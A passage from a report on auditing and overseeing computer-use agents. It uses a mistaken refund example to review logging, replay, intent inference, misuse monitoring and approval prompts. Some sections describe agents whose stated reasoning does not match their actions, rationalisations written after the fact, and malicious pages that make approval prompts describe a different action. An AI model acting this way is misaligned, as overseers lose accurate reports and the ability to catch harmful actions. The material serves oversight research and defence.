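Tactile first looks in the accessibility tree for an object's role, name, state, position and available actions. If the tree lists an enabled "Refund" button with a press action, Tactile can trigger that action without moving the mouse. If the tree has no useful name, Tactile uses text recognition to find the word "Refund" on the screen and clicks the middle of it. If that also fails, the agent has to find the target in the screenshot. Tactile converts all positions to a common coordinate system so that screenshot pixels aren't confused with Mac mouse coordinates.

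It also records which of these methods it used, which affects how much a reviewer can infer. An entry based on the accessibility tree can establish that the target was a button, but one based on text recognition shows only that the word "Refund" appeared at that position, and the word might have been a heading.

Tactile saves the list of possible targets as well as the one the agent chose. In one recorded run, an agent scheduled a meeting in Zoom. The first snapshot contained 52 possible targets, and a later one, with the date picker open, contained 468 elements. A reviewer can use these lists to distinguish three faults: the right target was missing, Tactile filtered it out, or the agent had it available and chose something else.

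In the benchmark, OpenAI's agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of macOS tasks with Tactile, up from 41.1% without it. The evidence that Tactile also makes runs easier to audit consists of example traces, which show that the information is available to reviewers. Nobody measured whether people found errors faster or more accurately with it.

*A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu et al., 2026) describes a recorder built to compare how sighted people and blind or low-vision people use Windows. Sixteen participants each attempted 60 everyday tasks, which produced 40.4 hours of recordings and 158,325 events. When someone presses the mouse button, the recorder uses the Windows accessibility interface to find the element under the pointer. It saves that element with its rectangle, the application, the window and the time. Looking up the element at the moment of the click, rather than in an earlier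 snapshot, avoids most of the timing problem.

The recorder saves the full accessibility tree less often. It takes a new snapshot when the focus moves to a different window, or when the tree has changed and 15 seconds have passed since the last snapshot. The snapshots could therefore miss a menu that opened and closed between them, even if the log includes the click on it.

Web pages require a second recorder because, as Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues explain, the operating system's interfaces show only the outer parts of the browser, such as tabs and the address bar. They use a Chrome extension to save the DOM whenever a page loads or its address changes, and to record typing and focus changes inside the page. In their list of events, the desktop recorder captures mouse clicks and the extension captures focus changes. A reviewer might therefore have to identify a refund button on a web page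 by matching a desktop click with a focus change in the browser at about the same time.

These recordings may not show whether a person or an agent performed an action. The A11y-CUA recorder detects mouse and keyboard input with the pynput software library. Shao and colleagues found an agent that used pynput to let its user stop a run by pressing Escape. When the agent pressed Escape to close a dialog, the software treated this as the user's command and ended the run. If a person and an agent share a computer, the log needs a separate field that records who performed each action.

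Some objects don't have a usable name to record. A control may have a role but no label, so the log would show that the agent pressed a button but not which one. The accessibility tree is often no help on a drawn canvas or a remote desktop, which leaves the reviewer with only the click position and a screenshot. A program may also have usable names for only some of its objects. In the video editor CapCut, menus and dialogs have names that Tactile can use, but the timeline and its trim handles don't. Names can also be wrong or out of date, and a wrong name could mislead a reviewer more than a missing one.

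Even with the correct name of the clicked element, a reviewer needs the rest of the screen. If the agent clicked "Refund", for example, the reviewer also needs to know what was in the amount field.

### Playback and re-execution

In products and papers, "replay" can mean either playback or re-execution. Playback means viewing the stored images and events from a past run, so it can show only what was recorded and can't change anything. Re-execution means issuing the recorded actions again, in the live system or a restored copy, which can uncover new information but can also cause new effects.

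BrowserOS records changes to the DOM while an agent uses its browser and rebuilds the page from them, so a reviewer can move through the session as they would a video. A synchronised list shows each action, usually with a screenshot. The recorder hides the contents of password fields and doesn't capture canvases or pointer movements. If the agent clicked on a map drawn on a canvas, the rebuilt page wouldn't show the map, and the reviewer would have to rely on the screenshot for that action, if there was one.

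Re-execution can be unreliable even under controlled conditions. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, needed repeatable runs to test whether agents could recover from mistakes. They worked in isolated test environments and started with successful runs, but still repeated each sequence of actions several times and kept only those that succeeded every time.

They also explain that identical screenshots don't guarantee the same result, because hidden parts of a system's state, such as a configuration file, can change without affecting the picture. They therefore treat a restored state as equivalent to the original only if the same later actions also produce the same outcome. A reviewer investigating a company's website usually can't apply this test because it requires resetting the system, which Bang and colleagues describe as often infeasible on production sites.

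Rerunning the seven actions from the refund log on the shop's live site would not show a reviewer what happened the first time. If the shop has moved the button, the last click would miss. If a search in the log now returns a different order first, the clicks could refund the wrong customer. If everything is still in the same place, the shop might issue a second refund or refuse because the first one went through.

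Named calls are less fragile in one respect, because moving a button on the page doesn't affect them. But repeating `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)` could also refund the customer twice, and the result would still depend on the order's current state.

The correct action can also change with the data. In the second workflow that Kadu and colleagues tested, an agent approves insurance claims, and the correct amount is either the claim minus the deductible or the current policy limit, whichever is smaller. In an invented example, a $900 claim has a $100 deductible and a $700 limit, so the correct amount is $700. If the insurer later reduces the limit to $600, replaying the recorded keystrokes would still enter 700, while running the agent again could produce 600 because it would decide from the new data. A reviewer would need the old limit to determine whether the original approval was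 correct.

Re-execution is most useful when the operator can restore a copy of the software and data from before the run. A reviewer could then test whether (812, 604) was on the refund button, or whether the page responded slowly enough to cause a bad click. For most deployed agents, playback is more realistic.

### What Copilot Studio stores

One deployed system, Microsoft's agent-building product Copilot Studio, has a transcript view that lists the agent's actions with reasoning messages and screenshots. By default, it also stores more detailed logs in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. These logs contain the type, coordinates and time of each action, the instruction, the machine, the websites and applications visited, and the credentials used. A "session replay" lets the reviewer step through the screenshots. In this report's terms, that is playback, because it doesn't perform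 the actions again.

This is much more than a bare click log, and a reviewer could use it to reconstruct many clicks. However, Microsoft's description of the detailed logs doesn't mention the name of the object at each position or the scale factor between the coordinates and the screenshots, so a reviewer might have to work out both from the images.

Administrators can choose between three levels of detail. "All data" is the default. "Data without screenshots" omits only the screenshots, and "Minimal" currently does the same. Without screenshots, an investigator with only these logs would have coordinates and times but no picture to match them to, which is the weakest form of evidence in the refund comparison.

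The images may still exist in the agent's transcripts, which Microsoft says include screenshots whichever level the administrator selects. This could help an investigator, but it could also surprise an administrator who selected "Data without screenshots" to protect customers' privacy.

The detailed logs last seven days by default. Administrators can extend this to about 64 years or keep the logs forever. Seven days may be enough to fix an agent that keeps failing, but a customer might not notice a wrong refund until their next monthly statement. By then, the detailed logs would be gone unless somebody had changed the setting or exported them. The less detailed transcripts might still be available.

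### The cost of keeping screenshots

Keeping screenshots for longer means storing more images of people's private information. A screenshot of a refund page might include the customer's address, their previous orders and an unrelated message notification. The operator can't capture only the refund amount unless something first identifies where it appears in the image.

With a named call, the operator can remove fields one at a time. If a refund call includes an email address, the software can delete it and keep the order number and amount. Someone has to choose the fields carefully, because removing the amount would do little to protect the customer's privacy and would leave an auditor unable to check a refund limit. Free text is harder to redact, because a field for the refund reason could contain a customer's medical details.

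DOM recordings fall somewhere in between. BrowserOS can hide passwords because the page marks password fields, but the same rule wouldn't hide a home address in an ordinary text field. BrowserOS also keeps the recordings on the user's computer, which limits who can see them but makes outside investigators depend on the user for access.

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues reduced the privacy risk by having participants use the research team's laptops and prepared documents, and they left microphone recordings out of the published dataset. A company can do something similar when it tests an agent, but not when the agent handles real customers, because their details have to be on the screen for it to do the work.

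Storage adds to the cost, although compression makes the amount hard to predict. If each compressed screenshot takes up 200 kilobytes and the operator keeps one for each of the seven refund actions, ten thousand refunds would require about 14 gigabytes. The same number of `refund_payment` lines would take up about 380 kilobytes, not counting timestamps and responses. Fourteen gigabytes isn't much for a company, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps per task would need far more. Copilot Studio's logs count towards the customer's database, log and file capacity, so customers have a reason to keep less.

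An operator could reduce both problems by storing only the area around each click. That would show that the agent pressed "Refund", but it might leave out the amount a few centimetres above. The software could instead take a full screenshot immediately before the commit, which would preserve the amount, and record only object names and typed values for the earlier steps. I think this is a reasonable compromise for short, routine tasks like refunds, provided the names are reliable. It would work less well if the mistake began earlier, for example if the agent misread a customer's message, because the operator would have no screenshot of that message.

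## Inferring what the agent was trying to do

A reviewer who has matched every click in the refund log to the right object knows that the agent refunded $840 on order 7731, but not why. To find out why, they have to group the actions into larger steps, guess what those steps were for, and decide how far to believe any explanation the agent gave.

### Levels of description

GOMS (goals, operators, methods and selection rules), a family of models from the 1980s, describes computer use at several levels. It breaks a goal into methods and each method into small operators, such as pressing a key. Analysts build these models from the top down, for a task they already understand, whereas a reviewer has to work from the bottom up, starting with a list of events and an unknown goal.

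Research on interface logs has addressed parts of this problem. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 system that sorted sequences of app screens into categories such as searching and composing. It also describes tools that look for series of actions that recur across users. In process mining, which reconstructs business procedures from software event logs, Abb and Rehse's 2024 reference model specifies the fields an interface log should contain. Standard fields make logs easier to combine, but they don't show that clicking a Save button and pressing Ctrl+S do the same thing.

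The paper's own system, MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing), deals with this by labelling actions at four levels:

- Operations are the physical inputs, such as a primary click, a keypress or a scroll.
- Functions and consequences describe what an input did in the interface. Pressing a button that closes a dialog box is `select ⟨button⟩ → close ⟨dialog box⟩`.
- Methods describe a short procedure, what it applied to and where, such as `add ⟨chart⟩ in ⟨spreadsheet⟩`.
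- Goals describe the outcome that one or more methods lead to, such as exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF.

Fixed rules assign the operations and functions, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, assigns the rest. For most fields, the model must choose from a list so that the same behaviour gets the same label in different runs. It writes the goals in its own words.

At the higher levels, a reviewer can compare runs whose raw logs look very different. Three screen-reader users in the study each converted a spreadsheet file to another format, and their runs all have the same label at the method level. One user pressed F12 to open the Save As window and finished in 42 actions, another used a menu shortcut and took 70, and the third went through the menu item by item and took 100.

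The table shows the refund labeled by hand with MAP's vocabulary. The labels assume that the log also names the objects, because MAP could assign only the operations and functions if the log contained just coordinates.

| Action in the log | Operation | Function and consequence | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| `left_click (318, 142)` | primary click | select ⟨search box⟩ → focus ⟨search box⟩ | search ⟨order 7731⟩ in ⟨website⟩ |
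| `type "7731"` | keypress | type ⟨search box⟩ → text input ⟨search box⟩ | search ⟨order 7731⟩ in ⟨website⟩ |
| `key "Return"` | keypress | select ⟨search box⟩ → open ⟨list⟩ | search ⟨order 7731⟩ in ⟨website⟩ |
| `left_click (655, 371)` | primary click | select ⟨list item⟩ → open ⟨form⟩ | open ⟨order 7731⟩ in ⟨website⟩ |
| `left_click (540, 448)` | primary click | select ⟨text area⟩ → focus ⟨text area⟩ | edit ⟨refund amount⟩ in ⟨website⟩ |
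| `type "840"` | keypress | type ⟨text area⟩ → text input ⟨text area⟩ | edit ⟨refund amount⟩ in ⟨website⟩ |
| `left_click (812, 604)` | primary click | select ⟨button⟩ → confirm ⟨form⟩ | edit ⟨refund amount⟩ in ⟨website⟩ |

The goal for the whole run would be something like "Refund $840 on order 7731".

This description barely identifies the commit. At the second level, the click that sent the money has the same label as a click that submits a newsletter form. At the method level, MAP has 13 labels, including `checkout` for completing a purchase, but none for refunds. Its instructions also tell the model to give a confirming action the same method as the step it confirms, so the last click is labeled as part of editing an amount. Another annotator might reasonably choose `checkout` or `unknown`. A company could add a refund label, but it would have to anticipate the need for one.

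The inferred goal is more misleading. MAP doesn't give the language model the user's instruction, so the model has to infer the goal from what the agent did. Since the agent refunded $840, an $840 refund looks like the goal.

The named call `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)` starts at about the method level. Its name and arguments identify the procedure and what it applied to, so a reviewer doesn't have to infer them from seven smaller events. Like those events, the call has no goal level unless the operator stores the instruction with it.

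### How often the labels are right

To test MAP, Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues labelled 30 runs by hand, containing 2,342 actions in total. The runs came from three datasets and were performed by sighted people, screen-reader users and agents. Two researchers independently labelled three runs and refined their instructions until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). One researcher labelled the other 27.

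MAP's labels matched the manual ones for 87.3% of consequences, 81.8% of target objects and 77.3% of changed objects. At the method level, they matched for 79.5% of methods and 86.7% of application or document types. These figures are averages over runs, so a run of 20 actions counts as much as one of 200, and MAP did worse on some of the long runs. In five synthetic agent runs, which contained 978 of the actions, agreement on the method averaged only 63.4%. Counted by action, the method-level label was wrong about 37% of the time, and this rate was nearly the same whether or not the label one level down was correct.

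Most of the mistakes were about where one method ended and the next began. Of 136 errors the researchers inspected, only 6.6% had the right boundaries but the wrong method. The others shifted a boundary, merged two steps or split one. Such errors may not matter much when comparing groups of users, but when someone is investigating a payment, a boundary that is off by one action can separate the commit from the step that explains it.

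In a larger set of 60,974 actions, MAP also gave a definite label rather than "unknown" in 99.2% of the fields that use fixed lists. This measures how often the lists contained a label MAP could use, not whether MAP picked the right one. The refund click would count as a success, since `edit` is a definite label. Nobody compared the goals, the level closest to the agent's purpose, with manual labels, so their accuracy hasn't been measured.

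### Guessing the instruction from the run

A more direct approach is to show somebody the screenshots and actions and ask what the user wanted. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a test for models. It used recordings that other researchers had made for training agents, in which a person carries out an instruction on a website or phone. The model gets the recording and has to write the instruction.

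Two descriptions can use different words for the same task, so the test needs a definition of a match. Let R(A) be the set of all reasonable runs that would fulfil task A in a given interface. A satisfies B if

R(A) ⊆ R(B)

which means that anyone who completes A has also completed B. Buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh satisfies buying a train ticket to Edinburgh, but not the other way round. Two descriptions match if each satisfies the other, and match partially if only one does. "Refund $840 on order 7731" and "Refund $480 on order 7731" don't match even partially.

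The test used two models from 2024, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Human judges assessed 100 of each model's answers on each dataset. Two language-technology specialists who didn't know the datasets also wrote descriptions for 50 recordings from each dataset. The table gives the share of full matches.

| Comparison | Web | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the original instruction | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the original instruction | 58% | 57% |
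| People with the original instruction | 80% | 76% |
| People with each other | 81% | 94% |

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) treats 80% and 76% as practical upper limits for models. It describes these figures as how often people's descriptions matched each other, but in the original study they are how often people recovered the instruction.

Two auditors who agree on what an agent was trying to do may have made the same natural but wrong assumption. On phones, the two people nearly always agreed, but about a quarter of their descriptions did not match the instruction. One instruction was to turn on WiFi on a phone where it was already on. The recording showed someone opening the settings and changing nothing, so people concluded that the user wanted to see the WiFi settings. In a web example, the user had asked for a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such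 truck was also the cheapest, and both people wrote that the user wanted the cheapest truck.

I don't think this is a strict ceiling. A model could beat people by learning which instructions are common in a dataset, and newer models probably read screens better than those from 2024. The percentages could also easily be off by ten points, since each set has only 50 recordings. But some of the missing information was never in the recording, so a model could only guess it.

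The test also leaves out the runs an investigator cares about most. Berkovitch and colleagues assume that each run achieved what the user wanted, and they excluded recordings of failed runs from the manual comparison. They would have discarded the recording of the $840 refund. If they had kept it, the best inference from the recording alone would have been that the user told the agent to refund $840, an instruction the user never gave.

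### Extraction in two stages

Cohen and colleagues wanted to do this task with a model small enough to run on a phone, so that screenshots wouldn't have to leave the device. Small models did poorly when given a whole run at once, so the researchers divided the work.

In the first stage, the model summarises one interaction at a time, listing the relevant details on the screen and what the user did. Its input also includes the interactions immediately before and after, because the next screen often shows what a click did. The model tended to add guesses about the user's purpose, so the researchers gave it a separate field for them, called "speculative intent", and deleted that field before the next stage.

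In the second stage, another model reads all the summaries and describes the overall intent. The researchers trained it on pairs of summaries and true instructions. At first the model learned to make things up, because the instructions contained details that the summaries had missed. The researchers fixed this by removing those details from the training answers.

Their score breaks the model's description and the true instruction into separate facts. Precision is the share of the model's facts that are in the true instruction, recall is the share of true facts that the model found, and F1 combines the two. With the two-stage method, the small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, scored 0.752 on web tasks, compared with 0.659 when it reasoned through the whole run at once. The much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730. On phone tasks, the small model scored 0.630 and the larger one 0.634. Scores varied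 by about 0.016 when the researchers repeated the measurement, so the two-stage method clearly helped the small model on web tasks, but the small model's lead over the larger one there is slight.

The method also shows where information is lost or added. The first stage lost 16% of the true facts, and the second lost 18% of those that remained. The second stage also invented 8% of the facts in the final descriptions. Of the other facts, 20% were in the summaries but not in the true instruction.

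A score averaged over facts is a poor guide when one fact decides whether the agent made a mistake. Suppose the true instruction was to refund $480 on order 7731, and the model's description gets the refund and the order number right but gives the amount as $840. Two of the three facts match, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and F1 is 0.67, slightly above the small model's average of 0.659 on web tasks. A reviewer relying on that description could still miss the agent's error.

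Deleting the guesses seems like a good habit for audit records too, because it separates what was on the screen from what somebody thought it meant. *Act2Intention* (2026), a newer benchmark for phone agents, instead has a model describe each action in no more than 20 words, ending with the action's purpose, so the model has to supply a purpose for every tap even if the screenshots don't show one. A second step groups the descriptions by intention, so a wrong guess about one tap could affect the whole group.

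Real records may also be messier than the ones in these tests. *FC-MIR* (2025), which infers intentions from phone screens to make recommendations, criticises earlier work for assuming that recordings are complete and the targets already marked. Cohen and colleagues, for instance, draw a red box around the object the user clicked. With many logs, a reviewer would first have to work out from the coordinates what was clicked.

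### Summarising runs to find misuse

Anthropic uses a similar two-stage method to check its customers' computer use for spam, fraud and other misuse. A single action often isn't enough to identify misuse. For example, someone who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm to defraud advertisers.

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a two-stage method. A language model first reduces each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a summary of a few hundred tokens that covers the user's intent, any real-world effects and details such as the languages used. The model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report cites particular interactions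 so that a human reviewer can check the originals.

This is easier than the intent-extraction task in one respect, because the summariser reads the prompt as well as the agent's actions. If the prompt for the refund contained "$480", a good summary could include both that figure and the one the agent entered.

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team compared summaries of single interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to determine whether the use was harmful. Both figures count ratings of at least "Mostly" on a four-point scale, which allows minor deficiencies. The post doesn't give the number of summaries they rated.

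A summary that reads "The agent refunded a customer for order 7731" could pass this test even though it omits the amount. The amount hardly matters to somebody looking for fraud rings, but it is what matters most to the customer. The ratings don't measure how often summaries preserve such details or whether people find errors faster with a summary than without one.

They also don't cover the reports on overall patterns, which Sumers and colleagues describe as harder to measure. Reviewers read each of these reports first and, if they agreed that it suggested a violation, checked the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The team found the reports highly reliable in practice. This procedure is good at catching false alarms, but if a report left out the harmful activity altogether, reviewers would have had no reason to open the original interactions.

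### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write a sentence or more before each action about what they are going to do. A reviewer would naturally start with this text, since it is the only part of the trace that explicitly states a purpose. Its value as evidence depends on how closely it matches the action.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, measured this for phone agents. At step n, let aₙ be the action the agent took, aₙ* the correct action according to the dataset, and f(cₙ) the action implied by the agent's text cₙ. They define two kinds of mismatch:

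execution gap: f(cₙ) = aₙ* and aₙ ≠ aₙ*

reasoning gap: f(cₙ) ≠ aₙ* and aₙ = aₙ*

With an execution gap, the text describes the right action but the agent does something else. In the refund example, the agent might write that it will enter 480 but actually enter 840. Dong and colleagues warn that a user who relies on a plausible explanation could authorise a harmful action. With a reasoning gap, the explanation is wrong but the action is right, so a reviewer might waste time on a correct step.

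In tests of six models on three datasets, execution gaps were more common than reasoning gaps in 14 of the 18 combinations. Larger models had smaller gaps, but the largest UI-TARS model, with 72 billion parameters, still had an execution gap in more than 10% of steps on one dataset.

Another model inferred which action each explanation implied, using the screenshot as well as the text. If an explanation was vague, the model might have inferred the right action from the screenshot and wrongly attributed it to the explanation. The researchers compared the model's judgements with those of human annotators and report consistently high accuracy, but they dropped the samples on which the annotators disagreed or couldn't decide. Unclear explanations are probably common among the dropped samples.

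The two gaps also don't show whether the explanation and the action agree when both are wrong, which matters for reviewing errors. An agent that wrote "The user wants $840 back" and then refunded $840 would fall into the same category as one that wrote "I'll cancel the order" and refunded $840.

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, directly compare an agent's stated plan with its action. For a nine-billion-parameter agent, the two agreed in 83.71% of the phone steps that their rules could judge. In one mismatch, the agent wrote that it would tap a visible "+" button but issued a command to launch an app. In another, it planned to swipe down but swiped up. After training designed to fix such mismatches, agreement rose to 89.74%. If mismatches occurred independently at these rates, a seven-step run would have about a 71% chance of containing at least one mismatch before the training and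 a 53% chance after.

An agent's actions can match its stated plan even when the plan is wrong. Cai and colleagues point out that training only for agreement between the two could teach a model to adapt its plan to justify a wrong action. They compared two versions of their agent on 30 difficult steps. In 24 of these, both versions did what they had planned, but the plan was wrong in 6 cases for one version and 11 for the other. An earlier version had gone wrong on all 30 steps, so these aren't typical error rates.

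The way developers train agents gives another reason for caution. *GUI-Libra* (2026) explains that most recordings of computer use contain little or no reasoning, so researchers have a language model write it afterwards. In one widely used approach, the model receives the instruction, the earlier actions and the action the person took, and writes a "thought" for that action. GUI-Libra filters out thoughts that describe a different object from the one at the recorded position. Training on explanations written to fit a known action may encourage an agent to produce plausible reasons whether or not they influenced its choice, although GUI-Libra doesn't test this.

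*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports experiments in a grid world, a simple simulated environment where an agent moves between squares. Editing the agent's reasoning text strongly changed which action it preferred. However, the preference usually settled well before the text ended, and changes in whether the agent's stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of the changes in that preference. The last sentences before an action in a trace may therefore come after the agent has effectively chosen it. A grid world is much simpler than a shop's refund page, so this is only suggestive.

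The GUI measurements come from phone agents much smaller than the leading commercial models, whose rates could be quite different. For now, I would treat an agent's explanation as a lead to check. It is most useful when it contradicts the action, because the reviewer then knows that something went wrong between the plan and the click. If the two agree, the reviewer still has to compare both with the user's instruction.

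### What a named call leaves open

A named call shows which operation the agent requested, but not why the agent chose those arguments. The table lists three invented explanations that could come before the same call.

| Agent's text | Call | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll refund $480 on order 7731." | `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)` | slip in writing the amount |
| "The user wants $840 refunded." | `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)` | misread instruction |
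| "The order total is $840, so I'll refund it." | `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)` | full refund in place of a partial one |

Without the first column, a reviewer can't tell these three cases apart. The call doesn't record whether the agent had the right figure and wrote it down wrongly, or had the wrong figure from the start. A click log has the same problem, since all three agents would type "840" in the amount field. The operator would want to know which happened, because the remedies differ. Comparing the amount with the agent's plan just before the call would catch the slip but miss the misread instruction. To catch that, the reviewer has to compare the amount with the user's original message.

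Other records can rule out some causes and suggest others. If the shop's books show that order 7731 came to $1,200, the agent didn't refund the whole order. If a screenshot shows a different order with a total of $840, the agent may have taken the figure from there. The operator could also add a required `reason` argument to the call. Reviewers would then find the explanation next to the action, but the agent would still write it, and it could be wrong for the same reasons.

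An operator who can restore a copy of the shop's data can get better evidence by running the agent several times with the amount in the instruction changed to $350. If it keeps refunding $840, the figure is probably coming from the order page. If it refunds $350 every time, the cause could be an occasional slip or something about the original wording, and the operator would need to rerun the original instruction to see how often the error recurs.

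## Watching and approving actions as they happen

After the agent types 840 into the refund's amount field, one more click will send the money from the shop's account. A person who knows the refund should be $480 can still stop it if they are watching or if the software requires their approval before that click.

### The case for visible clicks

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* that clicks are easier to follow than API calls. They compare the two kinds of agent on nine dimensions, including transparency, meaning how clearly a user can observe the agent carrying out a task. When an agent calls APIs, the user typically sees the result but not the operations that produced it. An agent that uses a graphical user interface (GUI) goes through the same steps as a person. Each click and text entry appears on the screen, so the user can watch, step in or change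 course.

An API agent can create a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar with a single call, while a GUI agent opens the calendar, fills in the form and saves the meeting. Someone watching the GUI agent could notice a wrong date before it saves.

The paper argues this but doesn't test what users of either agent notice. The claim is plausible for a short task in familiar software. A shop employee who has issued refunds on the same page would recognise the amount field immediately, even without knowing what an API is.

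But users can't always see an agent's clicks. Zhang and colleagues themselves describe vendors that wrap a graphical program in a "headless mode", which runs it without a visible window. A developer calls a function such as `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)`, and the software works through the program's menus to carry it out. The user sees no more of this than the user of an API agent would.

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing its work afterwards. Visible clicks mainly help with real-time monitoring, which requires someone to watch and so takes up the time an agent is supposed to save. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, one participant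 said that following an agent's reasoning too closely would make them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

Watching gets harder as runs become longer, faster or more numerous. An agent that acts every three seconds performs 1,200 actions an hour, and a person running three such agents has three screens to follow. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants paid close attention to the web page and the chat panel, but even when watching one agent, seven lost track of whether it was running, had stopped, had hit an error or was waiting for them. Seven participants had to pause the agent to keep up.

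People may not realise that their attention has slipped. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI. Participants could describe overseeing an agent less carefully, but they didn't necessarily notice it while it was happening. So an operator can't rely on watchers to report that they've stopped paying attention.

Software can display named calls too, which is the main reply to Zhang and colleagues. Before running `refund_payment(order=7731, amount=840)`, it could show the user "Refund $840 on order 7731". This takes a second or two to read and is easier to check than seven clicks. API calls are often invisible because developers didn't build a display for them, but they could add one.

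The display needs to be in ordinary language. Six participants in the 2025 study struggled to interpret the agent's raw inputs and outputs, such as the accessibility tree, and some misunderstood how the agent made its decisions. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier research in which showing more of an agent's execution made its behaviour harder to understand. A scrolling list of raw calls would probably have the same effect.

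One advantage of the screen is that it shows things nobody thought to include in an approval prompt. The refund page might show that the customer had already received a refund, or that the order came to $1,200. The one-line prompt would include these facts only if its designer had expected them to matter.

### What people noticed while overseeing an agent

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people oversee an agent that clicks. Dark patterns are interface designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw an agent on the other eight, without knowing that the study was about dark patterns.

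The agent was OpenAI's Operator, the most robust of six agents in an earlier phase of the research. Participants watched a recording of its work, with its written plan in one panel and the web page in another. They could pause the video. The researchers counted letting it continue as approval and skipping the rest as disagreement.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark patterns 85% of the time when they oversaw Operator and 72% of the time when they worked alone. According to the paper's text, oversight helped in 14 tasks, but its table of results shows an improvement in 10, no difference in 4 and a worse result in 2. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so small differences don't mean much.

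Some of the improvement probably came from Operator and not from the people watching it. In the earlier phase, Operator avoided 11 of the dark patterns without help and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. An overseer could do well on those 11 by letting the video play. The remaining five are a better test of human judgement:

| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
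|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded choices | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |

These five average 33% alone and 54% with oversight. Oversight still seems to help, but people overseeing a cautious agent fell for almost half of the designs it would have asked about.

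Participants were also less aware of dark patterns when overseeing the agent, reporting no awareness in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Tang and colleagues explain that overseers still avoided more dark patterns because they often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They could do this without identifying the dark pattern. Every task in the study contained a dark pattern, so the results don't show how many harmless tasks these overseers would have stopped.

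The researchers call the loss of awareness attentional tunnelling, meaning people looked only where the agent was working. Four participants focused only on the product the agent had selected and missed manipulative claims about other products. Two checked only the tab the agent had opened. One participant said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

Following the agent was also tiring. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the web page, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made a choice, even though they could see every click.

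This study is good evidence that people can watch a run without understanding it. It doesn't show whether clicks or named calls are easier to oversee, because no participant oversaw named calls. The recordings also made the job easier in some ways, because participants didn't have to wait for a slow agent and could pause whenever they wanted. But they were using fictional personal details and had little to lose.

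In the refund example, tunnelling might help, because the overseer would be looking at the amount field when the agent typed 840. Tunnelling would be a bigger problem if the important information were elsewhere on the page, such as in a note about an earlier refund.

### When the prompt says only "Submit"

Participants in the dark-patterns study almost always examined an action when the agent asked for confirmation, for instance before placing an order. This suggests a less demanding form of oversight, in which the agent works unobserved and asks for approval before committing an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Operator combines the two approaches by asking for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences and requiring active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. It also declines some high-risk tasks.

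How well a user can judge an action depends on the information in the approval prompt. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products ask "Allow this action?" without giving any context. Others show the raw command, which technical users can judge but most other people can't.

A prompt to approve a click can be accurate but uninformative. If the shop's refund button is labelled "Submit", software that builds the prompt from the label will show "The agent wants to click Submit. Allow?" The person who approves this hasn't seen the amount or the recipient. If the button were labelled "Refund", they would know what kind of action it is, but still not that the amount is $840.

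A malicious page can make the approval prompt false as well as vague. The page controls its own labels and supplies much of the text the agent reads, so it can influence a prompt based on either. The user might then approve a click described as saving a draft when it actually sends money.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, propose a prompt that shows what the click will do instead of what the page or the agent calls it. Their software sits between a browser agent and the page, and works in four main steps:

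1. **Read the pending action.** Before the click, the software finds the button in the DOM and reads the form around it. It extracts the recipient, the amount, any file to be uploaded and the site that will receive the form.
2. **Trace the values.** It compares the amount and any outside recipient with the user's instruction. If the user never mentioned one of them, the software marks the action as high-risk. It does the same if the user asked only for information and the agent is about to submit something.
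3. **Show the card outside the page.** The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't restyle it, cover it or add text. "Deny" is the default choice.
4. **Check again at execution.** As the request leaves the browser, the software compares its recipient and amount with the ones the person approved. If either has changed, it cancels the action and asks again. This deals with pages that change between the approval and the click.

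The instruction was "Refund $480 on order 7731", but the form contains 840. The card would show $840 with a warning that this figure isn't in the instruction. The card was designed to stop attacks, but it would also catch this ordinary mistake.

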